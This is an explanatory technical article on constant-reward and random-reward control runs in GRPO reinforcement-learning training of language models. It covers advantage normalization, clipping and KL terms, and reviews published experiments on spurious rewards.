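# Constant-reward controls and advantage collapse in group-normalized policy gradients

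## What is a constant-reward control, and how does GRPO turn rewards into updates?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model by giving the text it generates a score, called the reward, and adjusting the model's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. The trained model usually differs from its starting checkpoint in many ways, and the reward may not have caused all of them. For example, a model rewarded for correct answers to math problems might, after a few hundred steps, write longer responses and refuse fewer requests. The reward may have caused both changes, but other terms in the training loss, optimizer settings, rounding errors, or software bugs may also have contributed. Comparing the model before and after training cannot separate these causes, because they all acted in the same run.

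The remedy is a second run, a control called the null arm, without the suspected cause. The run on the reward under study is called the treatment arm, as in clinical trials. Because the null arm lacks the suspected cause, any change in it has another source. A change in the model that the reward did not cause is called drift.

A constant-reward arm is a null arm in which every response receives the same reward, say 1. The researcher keeps the prompts, number of samples, learning rate and other loss terms the same as in the treatment arm. The model still generates text and the optimizer still takes steps. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL algorithm for language models, reinforces a response only if it scores better than other responses to the same prompt, so when rewards are equal there is nothing to reinforce. If responses lengthen as much in this arm as in the treatment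 arm, the researcher has no grounds for attributing the extra length to the mathematics reward. A random-reward arm is similar, but assigns rewards at random, independently of the response.

### Policy, rollout, group and advantage

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which RL researchers call the policy. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training.

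The simplest way to learn from a rollout is the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992. It computes the change in the weights that would make the rollout more likely, multiplies that change by the reward, and takes a small step in the resulting direction. This works on average but is noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, for example, a wrong answer leaves the weights unchanged, and the change for a right answer is multiplied by 1 whether the model nearly always solves the problem or almost never does.

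Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, set out why the subtraction does no harm on average. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so a fixed number $b$ contributes

$$b\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

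where $s$ is the text so far, $a$ runs over the possible next tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$. What remains after the subtraction is the advantage, the number that multiplies a rollout's gradient. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

A good baseline is the policy's expected reward on the prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method before GRPO, estimates it by training a second network, the critic, which is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to avoid training a critic. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. This mean includes each rollout's own reward, which multiplies the average gradient by $(G-1)/G$ without changing its direction.

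GRPO then divides by the spread of the rewards. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \varepsilon}.$$

Together, these two operations are group normalization. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The formula in Shao and colleagues' paper omits it, but *AgentMath* (2025), which uses GRPO to train a tool-using model, includes it as $\delta$.

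When the reward arrives only at the end of a response, all its tokens get the same advantage. Mishra and colleagues treat this as GRPO's main weakness. The algorithm can rank whole rollouts, but it cannot give the one step that made a solution work more credit than the filler around it.

### One group by hand

If a model generates four rollouts for the prompt "What is 17 × 23?" and only the first and fourth reach the right answer, 391, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1.

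The mean is 0.5, so the differences from the mean are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each squared difference is 0.25, which makes the population standard deviation 0.5. Division gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, ignoring $\varepsilon$. (Software that computes the sample standard deviation, dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$, gets ±0.87.)

The update pushes up the probability of every token in the first and fourth rollouts, including any clumsy or mistaken steps on the way to 391. It pushes down the probability of every token in the second and third, including any correct arithmetic before the error. If all four rollouts have the same length and open with the same token, the four pushes on that token cancel because the advantages sum to zero. The model therefore learns from this group where the right and wrong rollouts differ. A push doesn't guarantee that a token's probability will move in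 the intended direction, because all the tokens share one set of weights and a step that helps one can disturb another.

The advantage for a given reward depends on the other rewards in the group. A correct rollout gets a larger advantage, and so pushes the update more strongly, when fewer of the others are correct. If only the first rollout had been correct, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0, 0 and the advantages about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58.

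### The full objective

The advantage is one ingredient of the quantity that GRPO maximizes. With an optional entropy term included, token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

$$J_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}+\alpha H_{i,t}.$$

GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each rollout, then over the $G$ rollouts of the group, and then over prompts to get the objective $J(\theta)$. Training software minimizes the loss $-J(\theta)$.

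**Probability ratio.** $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Before the first update on a batch, the two policies are the same, so the ratio equals 1, but its gradient equals the gradient of the token's log-probability. The gradient of the first term is therefore the advantage times the direction that makes the token more likely, as in REINFORCE.

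A logged loss of zero is not evidence that a run has stopped learning. In the group above, with every ratio at 1 and no other terms, the objective equals (1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0, but the update is not zero.

**Clipping.** A program can make several updates on one batch of rollouts, and the ratios then move away from 1. Clipping caps the effect of the ratio so that one batch cannot move the policy too far. With $c = 0.2$, take a token with advantage +1 whose ratio has reached 1.5. The smaller of 1.5 and 1.2 is 1.2, a constant, so the term no longer pushes the token up. With advantage −1 and a ratio of 0.5, the smaller of −0.5 and −0.8 is −0.8, and the downward push stops as well. But with advantage −1 and a ratio of 1.5 the minimum is −1.5, which is not the clipped value, and the push continues, since it pulls the token back towards where it started. (Most papers write $\varepsilon$ for the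 clip range too. It has nothing to do with the $\varepsilon$ in the advantage.)

**KL penalty.** The reference model is a frozen model, usually the starting checkpoint. The penalty $D_{i,t}$ estimates the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from it, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Writing $x$ for the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy, Shao and colleagues use

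$$D = x - \log x - 1.$$

This is 0 when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. It is about 0.19 where the policy has doubled the token's probability and about 0.31 where the policy has halved it.

**Entropy bonus.** $H_{i,t}$ is the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution, which is high when the policy spreads probability over many tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the objective favours high entropy. Shao and colleagues' objective has no entropy term, but training libraries offer one.

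### GRPO in 2024 and GRPO now

Shao and colleagues published GRPO in February 2024 as the last stage in training a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained on about 144,000 questions with rewards from a learned reward model, and accuracy on the MATH set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The most visible change in practice since then has been to drop the KL penalty. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, sets its coefficient $\beta$ to 0 by default. The library's manual page, *GRPO Trainer*, explains that several later studies found the penalty inessential and that leaving it out became common. Leaving it out also saves memory, because the program no longer has to load a reference model.

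TRL also makes one update per batch of rollouts by default, as Shao and colleagues already did. With only one update, the ratio stays at 1 and clipping has no effect. By default, verl, another open-source training library, makes four updates per batch, because its *Config Explanation* gives a batch of 1,024 prompts and mini-batches of 256. The ratios can then move away from 1 from the second update on.

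| Setting | Shao and colleagues | TRL default, per Hugging Face | Default in verl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per prompt | 64 | 8 | 1 (GRPO needs more) |
| KL weight β in the loss | 0.04 | 0 | off; 0.001 once switched on |
| Updates per batch of rollouts | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

Both libraries clip at 0.2. TRL divides by the group's standard deviation unless the user turns that off. It also sets weight decay, through which the optimizer steadily shrinks the weights, to 0.

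The KL penalty is still in use. verl's guide to the algorithm, *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, tells users to switch it on. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of settings for reproducing published work, lists a weight of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made GRPO famous, which is a fortieth of the 2024 value. The same recipe splits each batch of 8,192 rollouts into 16 mini-batches, so clipping could have an effect, but the clip range is 10 and hardly any ratio will reach it.

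Other variants are based on DAPO, a 2025 modification of GRPO. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains first on mathematics and then on other subjects, uses a DAPO-style objective with separate lower and upper clip bounds and no KL penalty. It also keeps a group only if at least one rollout is right and at least one is wrong. DAPO gives all tokens equal weight, which TRL now does by default. The original GRPO formula averages within each rollout first, so a token in a 100-token rollout weighs four times as much as one in a 400-token rollout. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the worked group would be +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5.

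An entropy bonus is optional in GRPO, and its default weight in verl is 0. TRL has a version that follows the Skywork-OR1 models. According to Hugging Face, this version raises the weight $\alpha$ whenever the policy's average entropy is at or below a target and lowers it otherwise. The weight may therefore change differently in a control run than in the treatment arm.

### Terms in the reward and terms in the loss

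A KL penalty or an entropy bonus can enter training in two places, and for a constant-reward arm the place matters a great deal.

PPO, as it was commonly used to train language models, puts the KL penalty inside the reward. In Shao and colleagues' notation, the reward for each token is the reward model's score minus $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss instead, which Shao and colleagues say keeps the advantage calculation simple. Current software supports both placements. verl has separate switches for KL in the reward and KL in the loss, and ModelScope's *Configuration Guide*, for a different training framework, lists separate functions for the two. Entropy can also go in either place. MaxEnt-GRPO's *Source code for maxent_grpo.config.grpo*, from a small open-source project, offers an entropy bonus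 in the reward and an entropy term in the loss as alternative objectives.

Suppose the first and third rollouts in the worked group have strayed from the reference model and each incurs a penalty of 0.2, while the other two incur none. Subtracting the penalties from the rewards changes them from 1, 0, 0 and 1 to 0.8, 0, −0.2 and 1. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation about 0.51, so the advantages are now +0.78, −0.78, −1.18 and +1.18. The penalties have changed all four advantages, including those of the two rollouts without a penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation has roughly doubled the size of the penalties. A penalty of 0.2 on all four rollouts would have canceled out when the program subtracted the mean.

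When the penalty is in the loss instead, the advantages stay at +1, −1, −1 and +1. The penalty adds its own gradient, weighted by $\beta$, which is not part of the group comparison, so a penalty shared by all four rollouts still affects the weights.

If a KL penalty or an entropy bonus is added to a constant task reward, the rewards that GRPO compares are not constant. If the same term is in the loss instead, the rewards are constant and the term acts on the policy separately.

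## Why does a constant reward make every advantage zero?

GRPO scores each rollout by how far its reward lies from the group's mean, and when all the rewards are equal that distance is zero. Suppose every rollout in a group of $G$ receives the reward $c$. (Here $c$ is the constant reward, not the clip range.) The mean is $Gc/G = c$, so each reward minus the mean is $c - c = 0$. The standard deviation is then 0 as well. Every rollout's advantage is therefore

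$$A_i=\frac{c-c}{0+\varepsilon}=0.$$

*BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) proves this for any constant $c$. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives it for rewards of 0 and 1 and calls the result advantage collapse. The size of $\varepsilon$ doesn't matter, because zero divided by any positive number is zero. *BV-Blend* uses $10^{-8}$, and *PowerAtlas* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses $10^{-6}$.

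Some papers leave $\varepsilon$ out, and the formula then gives 0/0, which is undefined. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point this out in *SCOPE-RL* and set the advantage to zero, as standard implementations do. A program with neither $\varepsilon$ nor this convention would ruin the model at the first constant group, because 0/0 in floating-point arithmetic produces NaN ("not a number"), and one NaN advantage can turn the gradient of the whole batch, and then the weights, into NaN.

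Zero advantages remove the reward from the update. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adopts the zero convention and proves that, for a group with equal rewards, the reward-driven part of the GRPO objective is zero for every setting of the weights $\theta$, so its gradient is zero too. An objective that is zero only at the current weights can still have a nonzero gradient, as the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 did before the first update. The paper adds that if the loss contains a KL penalty, only that term remains.

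### The value of the constant makes no difference

Nothing in the proof depends on $c$. A run that gives every response 0, a run that gives every response 1 and a run that gives every response −5 have the same advantages, and in exact arithmetic they are the same training run. If they start from the same checkpoint with the same prompts and random seeds, they sample the same responses and end with the same weights. Only the average reward in the log differs. (Rounding can break the exact zero for some values of $c$.)

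This follows from a more general property of the group comparison. Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that adding the same number to every reward in a group does not change the advantages. Rewards of 6, 5, 5 and 6 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. A constant reward of 1 is a constant reward of 0 with 1 added, so both produce advantages of zero.

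Under GRPO, giving every answer the same reward neither entrenches the model's existing behavior nor drives the model away from it, whether that reward is high or low. Likewise, as He and colleagues describe, a group of all-correct answers and a group of all-incorrect answers both contribute a gradient of zero in ordinary training. A researcher who runs one arm with $c=0$ and another with $c=1$ has therefore run the same control twice. This can help measure how much two runs differ by chance, but it does not test a second condition.

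The rewards need to be equal only within each group. A program could give 1 to every response to an algebra problem and 0 to every response to a geometry problem, and all the advantages would still be zero, because GRPO compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt.

### Zero for every sample and zero on average

Plain REINFORCE has no baseline, so a nonzero constant reward $c$ can still change the policy. The gradient for a sampled response $y$ is $c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, the reward times the direction that makes the response more likely. Averaged over the policy's responses, this gradient is zero because the expected reward is $c$ whatever the policy does. Subtracting a constant baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged for the same reason. But training uses the gradient of the sampled responses, which is generally not zero.

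The smallest example is a policy with one weight $\theta$ and two possible responses, "yes" and "no". The probability of "yes" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, a model that Bay and Yearick also use. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ for "yes" and $-p$ for "no". With $p = 0.8$, REINFORCE gives the following gradients.

| Sampled response | Probability | Gradient with c = 1 | Gradient with c = 0 | Gradient with c = −5 |
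|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| "no" | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | +4 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are all zero, but with $c=1$ or $c=-5$ no single sample gives a gradient of zero. With $c=1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, sampling "yes" raises the probability of "yes" from 0.800 to about 0.803, while sampling "no" lowers the probability of "yes" to about 0.787. Either response becomes more likely simply because it was sampled. With $c=-5$, the sampled response becomes less likely, and the step is five times as large.

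Over many steps these pushes add up to a random walk, which can move the policy away from its starting point in a direction that depends on which rollouts were sampled. Averaging over more rollouts makes the steps smaller but doesn't remove them. With $c=1$ and $p=0.8$, the standard deviation of the gradient is 0.4 for one rollout and 0.05 for the average of 64. The value of the constant therefore matters for REINFORCE, and only $c=0$ gives a run in which the reward has no effect.

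GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward before multiplying by the gradient of the log-probability. If the policy samples "yes", "yes", "no" and "yes" and each earns 1, all four multipliers are $1-1=0$. The gradients that would make "yes" or "no" more likely still differ, but GRPO multiplies both by zero. The reward adds no noise that would need to be averaged out, so this holds in every group.

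Unlike constant rewards, random rewards under GRPO produce nonzero advantages unless every response in a group happens to get the same reward. Rewards drawn independently of the responses favour no response on average, but each batch still changes the policy.

### Subtracting the mean is enough

Subtracting the mean makes the advantage zero, even without dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO omits the division and uses $r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$ as the advantage, which for a constant reward is $c-c=0$. Without a denominator, 0/0 never occurs, so the algorithm needs neither $\varepsilon$ nor a convention for handling it. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) uses this form with five rollouts per prompt. If all five fail and earn 0, the reward term in its gradient is zero and only the KL term is left.

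REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models, sets each rollout's baseline $b_i$ to the mean reward of the other $G-1$ rollouts. If every reward is $c$, the baseline is also $c$, and the advantage is again zero.

The two methods are in fact the same up to a constant factor. The sum of all the rewards equals $r_i + (G-1)b_i$. Dividing by $G$ gives the group mean, and subtracting that mean from $r_i$ gives

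$$r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i).$$

Bay and Yearick prove this identity for any set of rewards. In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the first rollout's leave-one-out baseline is 1/3, so its RLOO advantage is 2/3. Multiplying that by the factor, which is 3/4 here, gives the Dr. GRPO advantage of 0.5. Since the factor is never zero for groups of two or more, the Dr. GRPO advantage is zero exactly when the RLOO advantage is zero.

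All three methods give zero advantages under a constant reward because they compute the baseline from the rewards of the same group. A baseline from another source, such as PPO's critic, can differ from $c$, which makes the advantage nonzero.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced Dr. GRPO to remove two biases from GRPO. One bias arises because the original GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each rollout, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one, which can make wrong answers longer during training. Under a constant reward this bias disappears, because the advantage divided by the length is already zero. If responses lengthen in the treatment arm but not in the constant-reward arm, the cause may therefore be this bias rather than longer answers scoring better.

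Dividing by the standard deviation does matter when the reward is almost constant. Suppose a researcher sets the task reward to 1 for every response but forgets to switch off a bonus of 0.001 for neat formatting, and one rollout in a group of four earns it. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1.001. The standard deviation is about 0.00043, and with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ the advantages are about −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. A group with one right answer and three wrong ones would get about the same advantages, so GRPO trains on the forgotten bonus as strongly as it would on correctness.

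He and colleagues give a formula that shows how abrupt the change is. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, the squared advantages add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2=\frac{G\sigma^2}{(\sigma+\varepsilon)^2}.$$

They conclude that a group's contribution vanishes as $\sigma$ approaches 0. That is correct as a limit, but the sum stays close to $G$ until $\sigma$ is nearly as small as $\varepsilon$, and even at $\sigma=\varepsilon$ it is a quarter of $G$. With $\varepsilon$ at one millionth, hardly any bonus or penalty a researcher would design is small enough to have a negligible effect, so in practice the reward has to be exactly constant for the contribution to vanish. Small reward differences have less effect in Dr. GRPO, where the largest advantage in the example is 0.00075, although an optimizer that rescales small gradients can undo much of that reduction.

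### Clipping has nothing to act on

Clipping cannot move the policy in a constant-reward run, although people often claim it can. For each token, the reward-driven part of the objective is the smaller of $\rho A$ and its clipped version, which limits $\rho$ to between 0.8 and 1.2 when the clip range is 0.2. Because a constant reward makes $A = 0$, both values are zero for any $\rho$.

| Advantage | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.5 |
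|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 (clipped) |
| −1 | −0.8 (clipped) | −1 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, both numbers are zero whatever the ratio is, so the smaller of the two is also zero. Hu and colleagues' proof depends on this step.

The gradient leads to the same conclusion. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes clipping as a mask on the gradient. Leaving aside the averaging over tokens and rollouts, one token contributes

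$$M\,\rho\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta,$$

where the mask $M$ is 0 if clipping has stopped the push on that token and 1 otherwise. Clipping can delete a term from the gradient but cannot add one. When $A=0$ the term is zero with or without the mask. It also makes no difference which of the two equal numbers the software treats as the smaller, because the gradient of each is zero.

The ratios can move away from 1 in a constant-reward arm. If the program makes four updates per batch and the loss contains a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, the first update can change the policy, so the ratios can differ from 1 at the second. They can also differ from 1 before any update, because many programs generate rollouts and compute gradients with different software, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In asynchronous training, the rollouts come from an older copy of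 the policy. None of this changes the advantages, which depend only on the rewards. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), which analyses asynchronous training, still assigns zero advantage to every group with identical rewards.

A program that counts a token as clipped whenever its ratio is outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 may report a positive clip fraction during a constant-reward run, even though clipping has no effect on the update. A positive fraction means that something other than clipping has moved the ratios.

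Clipping matters a great deal once some advantages are nonzero. In the experiments of *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, a simplified algorithm that kept clipping but no longer weighted the gradient by the ratio performed almost as well as GRPO, while plain REINFORCE, without clipping, collapsed. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) points out that clipping does not cap the ratio when the advantage is negative and the ratio is above 1, which is one of the four combinations of sign and ratio.

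The claim about clipping probably comes from runs with random rewards, where upward and downward updates cancel only on average. Clipping blocks some of these updates but not others, so they may no longer cancel on average.

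## What happened when models were trained on constant and on random rewards?

The clearest published constant-reward arm is one run in a study of random rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO. They replaced the usual check of the answer with a weighted coin, so that each response earned 1 with probability γ and 0 otherwise, whatever it contained. They tried γ = 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.001 and 0. At γ = 0 every response earns 0, so that run is a constant-reward arm. (Rulin Shao, the first author, is not the Zhihong Shao of the GRPO paper.)

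Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, did not improve with γ = 0. It rose by about 15 to 20 percentage points with each of the other four values of γ, even though random rewards carry no information about which answers are right.

### The constant-reward run

Each training step sampled 16 responses to each of 64 problems, 1,024 rollouts in all. The program split these into mini-batches of 128 and made eight updates per step. The learning rate was 0.0000005, the clip range 0.2 and the sampling temperature 1. The loss contained no KL penalty and no entropy bonus. The published curves cover about 250 steps, or 2,000 updates.

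Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, the loss cannot change the policy when the reward contributes nothing to it. Shao and colleagues therefore expected no change at γ = 0, and the run tests the derivation in its simplest case.

The June 2025 version of the paper describes this run in three sentences and one curve. It gives no final score, no number of seeds and no comparison of the weights before and after training. The curve shows only accuracy, and a model's responses can become longer or more repetitive while its accuracy stays the same. The list of settings also omits weight decay, which can change the weights even when the gradient is zero. The result is good evidence that 2,000 updates under a constant reward did not produce the gain seen in the other runs, but weaker evidence that the model stayed exactly the same.

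The test is also limited because it used a constant reward of 0. Plain REINFORCE would not have changed the model at that reward either, so the run cannot show that GRPO's subtraction of the group mean worked. A run at γ = 1 could have shown it. The algebra leaves little doubt that the model would not change in that run either, but a faulty implementation could pass the test at 0 and fail it at 1.

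Few experiments seem to have deliberately included a constant-reward arm. Later work on the same puzzle has concentrated on random rewards, and runs in which every response happens to fail were not designed as controls. The closest experiment is a simulation. *What Does "True Minus Random" Estimate?* (Gao, 2026) compared GRPO training on fair-coin rewards with a frozen policy. Without other terms in the loss, a constant-reward arm should behave like the frozen policy. Across five levels of starting accuracy, random rewards changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. But the simulator describes each problem only by the probability that the model's most common answer is correct. It doesn't represent writing style, so it can't reproduce the changes in style that Shao and colleagues saw in a real model. Gao also checked the broader analysis on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, but by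 selecting among sampled answers, without any RL training. That check used one score for both the frozen and random conditions, so it assumed that they were equal.

### Why γ = 0.001 differs so much from γ = 0

At γ = 0.001, only one response in a thousand received a reward, yet the model improved about as much as it did at γ = 0.5. Group normalization is the reason such a rare reward can have any effect.

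In a group of 16, the probability that no response earns a 1 is $0.999^{16}$, or 98.4%. All advantages in such a group are zero, exactly as in the constant-reward arm. The probability of exactly one 1 is

$$16\times 0.001\times 0.999^{15}\approx 1.6\%.$$

The mean reward of such a group is 1/16 = 0.0625 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.0625\times 0.9375}\approx 0.242$. The lucky rollout therefore gets an advantage of

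$$\frac{1-0.0625}{0.242}\approx 3.87=\sqrt{15},$$

and each of the other 15 gets about −0.26. No set of rewards can give a rollout in a group of 16 a larger advantage than this. In a group with eight 1s and eight 0s, by comparison, every advantage is +1 or −1. Lowering γ makes reward-driven updates rarer, but normalization keeps them from becoming weak when they occur.

With 64 groups per step, about one group per step has mixed rewards. Roughly 36% of steps have none, which makes them constant-reward steps. Over 250 steps, the model learns from about 250 mixed groups out of 16,000. The same calculation for the other values of γ gives the following.

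| γ | Groups with mixed rewards | Average size of an advantage | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 0.97 | up about 15–20 points |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 99.7% | 0.88 | up about 15–20 points |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.008 | up about 15–20 points |
| 0 | none | 0 | no improvement |

The third column gives the average over all rollouts, including those in groups where every advantage is zero. This average falls by a factor of about 125 from γ = 0.5 to γ = 0.001. Shao and colleagues report that the speed of improvement varied with γ, but all four runs eventually reached similar accuracy. An optimizer that rescales small gradients could partly explain this.

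A random-reward arm with a very small γ is therefore a poor substitute for a constant-reward arm. A reward function that mistakenly returns 1 instead of 0 for one response in a thousand would have the same effect as the random reward, and a researcher who looked only at the average reward of 0.001 might well mistake the run for a constant-reward run.

### How clipping could give noise a direction

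Shao and colleagues reject the explanation that the gains occur because most of the model's responses are correct and random rewards therefore mostly reinforce correct ones. If 60% of responses are correct, then about 60% of the rewarded ones are correct, but so are about 60% of the penalized ones. GRPO's advantages sum to zero in each group, so the upward and downward pushes on correct responses cancel on average.

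Their own explanation is a bias from clipping. Consider a token whose advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability. While its probability ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, the two pushes cancel on average. Above that range clipping stops only the upward push, so the average push is downward. Below it clipping stops only the downward push, so the average push is upward. With clip range $c$ and ratio $\rho$, the average gradient is

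$$\mu\times\begin{cases}+\nabla_\theta\,\rho & \text{if } \rho<1-c\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-c\le\rho\le 1+c\\ -\nabla_\theta\,\rho & \text{if } \rho>1+c,\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is half the average size of an advantage. With a constant reward $\mu$ is zero, and the bias disappears for every ratio.

The derivation assumes that a rollout's advantage is independent of its ratio. This is reasonable if the program uses each rollout for only one update, as the split of 1,024 rollouts into eight mini-batches of 128 suggests. The assumption would fail if the program made several passes over the same rollouts, because a positive advantage in the first pass would raise the rollout's ratio before the second.

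The bias pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities, but it favours likely tokens because the clip range is proportional to the old probability. A token with an old probability of 0.85 would be pushed down only above 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach. The bias can therefore only push this token up, which happens when its probability falls below 0.68. A token with an old probability of 0.02 is pushed down as soon as it passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that over many updates this asymmetry concentrates probability on whatever the model already tended to write.

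Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it had no interpreter and had to make up the code's output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. During training on random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6%. Other models lacked a habit that was both common and useful. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote no code. Its fine-tuned version wrote code in 98% of answers, but those answers were right only 21% of the time, compared with 40% for answers without code.

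Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping was responsible by removing its effect in three ways. They switched it off in the loss, raised the mini-batch from 128 to 1,024 rollouts, or cut the number of problems per step from 64 to 8. The second and third changes leave one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. The run with clipping gained about 21 points, and its average token probability rose. None of the three runs without clipping repeated the gain in 650 steps.

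Repeating the experiment with different random seeds gave less clear results. Runs with clipping improved consistently, and runs with one update per batch stayed within a stable range. But runs with clipping switched off in the loss varied widely, and some reached high accuracy by chance.

The two stable conditions are weaker evidence for the clipping account than they first appear, because they made one update per step instead of eight. Their 650 steps contain as many updates as about 81 steps of the clipped run, and the 200 steps shown for the repeated runs contain as many as 25. When clipping was removed but all eight updates were kept, accuracy sometimes rose sharply. On average, the runs without clipping did not improve, which fits the derivation, but a single run can clearly improve a lot without clipping.

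The clipping explanation also fits the run at γ = 0.001 poorly. The bias is proportional to $\mu$, which is about 125 times smaller there than at γ = 0.5. Clipping can also act only on a mixed group whose ratios have already moved away from 1. With about one mixed group per step, there is often no earlier reward-driven update in the same step to move them, though the optimizer's momentum could still do so. The derivation does not explain how so small a bias could produce an equally large gain.

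In the June 2025 version of the paper, Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they present the clipping bias as the explanation.

### The same coin, different outcomes

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards in 2025 to test RL algorithms. Because random rewards don't favor any response, an algorithm that follows the true gradient should leave average performance unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with four algorithms. RLOO and REBEL raised accuracy under correct rewards but left it flat under random ones. REBEL fits the change in two responses' relative log-probability to the difference between their rewards. PPO and GRPO, which both use clipping, changed accuracy considerably under random rewards. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

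RLOO's advantages under random rewards are also nonzero, but in these runs the noise caused no visible change. Unlike RLOO, GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation and uses clipping. Of these two differences, only clipping can introduce a bias. The division cannot favour any response on average, because with independent coin flips every rollout in a group has the same chance of each advantage. It can still make the noise larger. At γ = 0.5 the standard deviation is close to 0.5, so dividing by it roughly doubles the advantages.

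Oertell and colleagues saw such a bias in a much smaller problem, a choice between two options that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start and REINFORCE did not, which agrees with the clipping account. Their language-model result agrees with it less well. One seed improved and another got worse, which looks more like amplified noise, since a consistent bias should push different seeds the same way. Shao and colleagues, however, found consistent gains for the same model when clipping was on.

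In December 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues directly challenged the clipping account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, arguing that clipping carries no useful learning signal. They trained models from the Qwen-Math, Llama and QwQ families, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on rewards assigned by a fair coin flip. They report gains in Llama and QwQ as well as Qwen-Math, whereas Shao and colleagues found that random rewards generally failed to help Llama models.

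Their theoretical argument splits the clipped objective into the unclipped objective and a correction, and then bounds the average size of the correction. For a small step size $\eta$ and a response of $L$ tokens, the main part of the bound is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2e\,(G-1)}}{\pi_{\min}}\;\eta\sqrt{L},$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the lowest probability that the policy gives any token. The correction therefore shrinks with the step size. But a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more and gives most of them almost no probability, so dividing by $\pi_{\min}$ can make the bound enormous. A bound on the size of each correction also leaves open whether small corrections in the same direction add up over thousands of updates. The theorem alone does not rule out the account of Shao and colleagues.

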